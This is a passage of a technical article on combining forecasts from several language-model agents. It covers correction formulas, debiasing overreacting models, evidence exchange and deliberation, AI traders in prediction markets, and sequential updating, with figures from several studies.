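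These proofs apply to agents who reason perfectly and know how the evidence is spread among them. Language models may fall short of this. A model that assumes every other agent thinks as it does will predict its own forecast, so its answer no longer isolates the shared news. In the example, the first agent would answer +3 in both cases, and the formula would give 12 − 2 × 3 = 6, which is wrong both times. If every agent answered this way and the operator averaged the answers, the formula would return the plain average. The formula also multiplies any mistake in Q by n − 1, so in a pool of ten, an answer that is off by 0.1 shifts the result by 0.9. Asking every agent and averaging the answers reduces the random part of this mistake but not a bias they all share.

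An operator who saves what each agent reads can measure the shared part directly by running one agent on only the documents that all of them have seen. That agent's forecast is then the starting point for extremizing. Suppose the prior is 50%, the shared documents support 60%, and each of four agents reaches 70% after adding a document of its own. Each private document multiplies the odds by 1.56, so all four together move the forecast from 60% to 90%. Treating the four forecasts as independent moves from 50% would count the shared documents four times and give 97%.

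## Whether to change the forecasters instead of the average

A correction formula adjusts the average but leaves each forecaster's mistakes in place. An operator whose forecasters all overreact may prefer to fix the forecasters, but in the one-update model this makes the plain average worse.

Lowering θ from 0.5 to 0 reduces each member's gain from 0.6 to 0.4 and its average squared error from 0.70 to 0.60. But if all the noise is private, the members' average forecast gets worse. Its error rises from 0.43 to 0.48 for two members, from 0.21 to 0.38 for ten, and from 0.16 to 0.36 for a very large pool, whose consensus coefficient rises from +0.67 to +1.5.

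Overreaction had offset part of the average's lag, and curing it exposes the rest.

Contests that tempt people to exaggerate their private signals can also make the average forecast more accurate. In the model in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, the contestants' average is more accurate than the average of truthful forecasters because the contestants exaggerate.

### After rescaling

The disadvantage disappears if the operator also rescales the average. Suppose ten members' signals average +2. The members' forecasts average +1.2 if they overreact and +0.8 if they react correctly, while someone who saw all ten signals would forecast +1.74. Multiplying +1.2 by 1.45 or +0.8 by 2.17 gives +1.74, and the average squared error is 0.13 either way.

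The operator has to refit the factor after debiasing the members, though. Applying the old factor of 1.45 to the debiased members gives only +1.16 and an error of 0.23, worse than the original pool's error of 0.21 with no correction.

If all members overreact equally, one factor for the average is enough. Unequal overreaction causes more error, because the members that overreact most get too much weight. If five of the ten members use a gain of 0.8 and the other five use 0.4, the average has an error of 0.143 even with the best factor, compared with 0.130 if the operator corrects each member first. The operator can correct the members without any training by multiplying each member's revisions by 1 plus that member's coefficient. For example, a coefficient of −0.5 halves the member's revisions.

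### When members share their noise

Debiasing also improves the plain average if the members share most of their noise. The table shows the average squared error for a very large pool.

| Common share of noise (λ) | Overreacting members | Debiased members | Either pool, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
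| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The two pools are equally accurate when λ is two thirds, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of two overreacting members. The debiased pool is better when λ is higher. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured correlations of 0.91 between copies of one model and 0.59 between different models, so debiasing probably helps an average of repeated runs and may hurt an average of different models. Their figures come from Fermi problems, though, so an operator should measure λ for their own pool.

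### Training a model on correct forecasts

Gao and colleagues removed most of a single language model's overreaction by training it further. The model, Qwen3-32B, had overreacted at every level of persistence in their forecasting game, and they trained it on about 30,000 rounds of the same game. Each example paired the past values of a series with the correct forecast, which they could calculate because they had generated the series. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a set of added ones, usually less than 1% of the total. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

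On series the model had not seen, its individual coefficients were between −0.46 and −0.26 before training and between −0.07 and 0 after it. After training, none of the six was statistically significant, but all were still slightly negative, so a little overreaction may remain.

A slope near zero doesn't prove that the forecasts are right, and their spread is more informative here. For the series with no persistence, the correct forecast is always zero. The standard deviation of the model's one-step-ahead forecasts fell from 18.9 to 4.0 after training, but its two-step-ahead forecasts were still too high by 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 12. Variation in the two-step-ahead forecasts makes revisions larger without affecting the final error, so it moves the slope closer to zero.

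The results for stock returns were more mixed. Training took the model from predicting that trends would continue to predicting too much reversal. It gave the latest month's return a weight of −0.12, while the weight that fitted actual returns was −0.05. Its forecasts averaged 2.9% a month, but stocks actually returned 1.1%, an average the untrained model had got right. However, the stocks that the trained model favoured did slightly better than others, whereas those the untrained model favoured had done slightly worse. Prompting helped less than training, as a warning against extrapolation cut the weight on the latest month only from 0.39 to 0.23.

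Gao and colleagues measured single forecasts, so they did not test what training does to a pool. In their game every member would see the same series, so training should help the average about as much as it helps each member. If members had private evidence instead, then under the model, training would make the plain average lag more. The method also requires an AI model whose weights the operator can change and, ideally, known correct forecasts, but real events supply only outcomes.

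### Exchanging evidence before averaging

Another way to change the forecasters is to let them see one another's evidence, which can correct a problem that rescaling can't. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that a weighted average gives shared information the right weight but gives private information too little. Putting extra weight on a forecast increases the weight on both, so the operator has to either underweight the private information or overweight the shared information.

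In the earlier case, each member sees the same public statistic and a private report, each with a noise variance of 3. If all members use both correctly, the average of a very large pool has an error of 0.48. Multiplying that average by the best factor lowers the error only to 0.43, because this also magnifies the statistic's noise. If the members exchanged their reports, the noise in them would cancel, and the members would know the true change exactly.

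But members that overreact can also overreact to the pooled evidence. The next table is again for ten members with only private signals. Its last column gives the factor that corrects the average. With that factor, all four pools have an error of 0.13.

| Members | Evidence | Error of the plain average | Correct factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreact (θ = 0.5) | One signal each | 0.21 | 1.45 |
| Use the correct gain | One signal each | 0.38 | 2.17 |
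| Overreact (θ = 0.5) | All ten signals | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Use the correct gain | All ten signals | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Debiasing alone makes the plain average worse, and so does exchanging evidence alone. Doing both makes it as accurate as it can be.

The third row assumes diagnostic expectations, under which a member exaggerates any news by half. If members are instead overconfident, and believe that every signal has a noise variance of 0.67 when it is really 1.5, exchanging evidence without debiasing lowers the error from 0.21 to 0.14. This is because they use a gain of 0.94, only slightly above the 0.87 that ten signals justify. Whether it is safe to exchange evidence without debiasing therefore depends on why the agents overreact, which nobody has settled for language models.

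### Deliberation between agents

Li and colleagues also tested information sharing in their experiment, which gave three copies of GPT-5.4 mini partly different documents. After a first forecast, each agent received the other two agents' arguments and the full text of the documents they cited, but not their probabilities.

On some questions, the exchange corrected errors that no formula for the average could correct. One question asked whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin again by 30 November 2025. Two agents read coverage of the two leaders' August summit in Alaska, counted it as the new meeting and said 97%. The third had documents showing that the summit was over and no new meeting was planned, and it said 3%. The average was 66%, and extremizing it from a low base rate would have raised it further. After the exchange, the agents said 7%, 4% and 8%, and the meeting did not happen.

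The average effect was small, however. When the agents with different documents forecast once without exchanging anything, their average had a Brier score of 0.170, compared with 0.165 after the exchange, a difference that could be due to chance. Exchanging only probabilities gave 0.169.

Agents can also talk one another out of a correct view. On a question about how often Elon Musk would post in one week, one agent misread a statistic and forecast 62%, while the others forecast 12% and 8%. After the exchange, the first agent lowered its forecast to 18%, but the other two raised theirs to 18% and 31%, away from the outcome.

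Exchange between agents can't supply evidence that none of them has. Asked whether the American football player Jaelan Phillips would be traded, three agents with no news of a trade lowered their average from 21% to 13%, and then he was traded. Exchange also fails when all the agents' documents mislead in the same way. On whether Starbucks would say "Comparable Sales" on an earnings call, all three agents stayed near 94% because their documents were full of the company's usual phrase, "Comparable Store Sales". The question required the shorter phrase, and it resolved no.

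After the exchange, Li and colleagues moved the average toward 30%. They halved its distance from 30% if it was above, so 70% became 50%, and cut the distance by a fifth if it was below. The score improved from 0.165 to 0.158 on the questions used to choose the adjustment, and from 0.221 to 0.201 on a separate set. The average therefore needed shrinking, as in the third row of the table. However, the same adjustment also improved single agents, which tended to overestimate the probability of yes.

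The shrinking also improved the score of the agents that had debated with every document, from 0.182 to 0.165. The gap between them and the agents with different documents was then no longer significant. Correcting the average therefore gave part of the benefit that had seemed to come from changing the forecasters.

Giving the models more evidence can also do harm. In Schneider and Schramm's study, extra information did not make forecasts more accurate, and they say it may have made the models overconfident.

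### Sharing numbers and herding

A study of human forecasters shows why the agents should exchange evidence rather than forecasts. Analysts, amateurs and students forecast company earnings on the website Estimize. According to Washington University in St. Louis, Huang and Da found that the average Estimize forecast beat the Wall Street consensus nearly 57% of the time when users could see one another's estimates and 64% when they couldn't. Seeing the estimates made individuals more accurate but the average less accurate, because people moved toward the crowd and left some of their own evidence out of their forecasts.

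An operator who judged agents one at a time would have concluded that showing them the crowd's forecast improved their forecasts. Detecting herding requires both the individual and the pooled scores.

### AI traders in a market

Agents in a prediction market share no documents, but each trade moves a price that the others can see. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether language models can infer what other traders know from the price. Three agents took turns trading on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. Each privately knew the answers to one or two of three yes-or-no questions, and the three answers together always determined the outcome. An automated market maker accepted every trade, and its rules reward a trader who considers only the current round for moving the price to its own probability estimate. In theory, rational traders bring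 the price to the truth in every version of the experiment.

Suppose the event happens only if all three answers are yes, and they all are. The first trader knows one answer and moves the price to 25%. The second infers from this that the first answer is yes and moves the price to 50%. The third moves it to 100%. Averaging their separate forecasts would give only 25%.

The table compares the markets' results with the average of the separate forecasts, which follows from the rules. The typical market is the median of 1,772 markets run in January 2026 with eight models, some of them small. The last column covers 144 markets for each version, run in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

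| The event happens if | Actual answers | Average of separate forecasts | Truth | Typical market, January | April markets within 10 points of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 75% | 100% | About 100% | 81% |
| All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 17% | 0% | About 0% | 100% |
| All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 25% | 100% | 73% | 51% |
| Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 50% | 0% | 50% | 17% |

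In the last version, each trader knows the other two traders' answers but not its own. The first trader moves the price to 50% and the second leaves it there. The second trader would have moved the price if it could have ruled out some cases, so a perfect third trader could deduce the truth from the unchanged price. The models mostly couldn't make this deduction, and the typical market was no better than an average.

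In this version, the stronger April models were more cautious but no better at inferring what information the other forecasters had. The share of markets that ended more than 90 points from the truth fell from 30% to 10%, while the share that ended near 50% rose from 38% to 66%.

Letting the traders post public comments did not help, although honest comments would have solved every market at once. The traders compete for a fixed amount of money, and they wrote an average of 84 words in their private notes but 40 in public. Longer trading and information about earlier markets' results did not help either.

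An operator who controls all the agents has little reason to make them trade, because giving one agent all three answers solves the problem directly. A market makes more sense when the agents belong to different owners who won't share their evidence.

### One agent that updates step by step

A single agent can also collect the evidence and update on it piece by piece. In the earlier bill example, such an agent would reach the correct 87% without any averaging.

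Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecaster in which a language model rewrites a short record after each search. The record contains the model's current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. The model takes up to ten steps, and the system averages the log-odds of the forecasts from five independent runs.

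Murphy tested the system on 400 past ForecastBench questions, using a scale on which always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. It scored 73.8, compared with 70.8 for Cassi's system and 69.9 for a baseline that repeated market prices and used historical rates for the other questions. On market questions, Murphy's was the only system to beat the market price by a significant margin.

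Murphy then removed or changed parts of the system, with market prices hidden. Removing the written record lowered the score by 3.0 points, running all the searches at once instead of one after another lowered it by 3.8, and removing search altogether lowered it by 4.6. The loss from simultaneous searches came entirely from dataset questions. That version did slightly better on market questions, though not significantly.

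Accuracy seems to depend heavily on what the agent carries from one step to the next. Li and colleagues also tested a sequential design, in which five agents handled the evidence in turn and each updated the previous agent's probability. Its Brier score was 0.252, worse than always answering 50% and worse than one agent that read everything at once (0.206). Language models often overreact to single results, and when a chain passes on mainly a number, later agents have little chance to notice the mistake. But the two tests used different models and questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the written record.

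Averaging five of Murphy's runs instead of using one added 1.2 points, and recalibrating the average made no significant difference. So this average needed little extremizing, unlike the average of ten runs in the AIA Forecaster. Separate runs can still find different information. The runs' forecasts of whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by a deadline had a standard deviation of 20 points. One run became sceptical after working out that the site uses static maps. If the other runs missed that fact, averaging diluted its effect on the forecast.

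### An order of work

The operator should first measure how much evidence the agents have in common, using their reading logs and the slope relating one agent's errors to another's revisions. If that slope is clearly positive, the agents hold useful evidence that the average doesn't fully reflect. If it is negative and the logs overlap almost completely, the agents have little to exchange, and new sources or different models would help more.

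If the agents do have private evidence, the operator must next decide whether they should exchange it. The agents should first forecast alone, and the operator should save those forecasts. The agents can then share documents and arguments but not their probabilities, or the operator can give all the documents to one well-designed agent. Exchange helps most when an agent may hold a decisive fact. It helps less when the documents are repetitive or the operator suspects that many are false, since exchange also spreads persuasive but mistaken arguments.

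Debiasing should come after the agents exchange evidence, because they may react differently to pooled evidence than they did to their own. The operator should rerun the two-draw regression for each agent and correct each one separately, by scaling its revisions or by training it. If the agents overreact about equally, the operator can skip this step and correct only the average.

The operator then combines the forecasts, weighting different models equally unless there are enough past questions to estimate better weights. Only then does the operator fit the correction factor, using forecasts that the pool made in its current form. In the ten-member example, the right factor is 1.45 before any changes and 1.00 after both exchange and debiasing. Keeping the old factor after both changes would give an error of 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the original average.

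The last step is to test the new pool on new questions while still running the old one. Comparing the two pools on the same questions is much more precise than comparing scores from different periods, because the luck in the outcomes largely cancels. If the pools' forecasts typically differ by 5 percentage points and their typical error is 0.4, the difference between their Brier scores has a standard error of about 0.002 over 400 independent questions. An improvement of 0.005 would then be detectable, even though 400 questions give only a rough estimate of the consensus coefficient.
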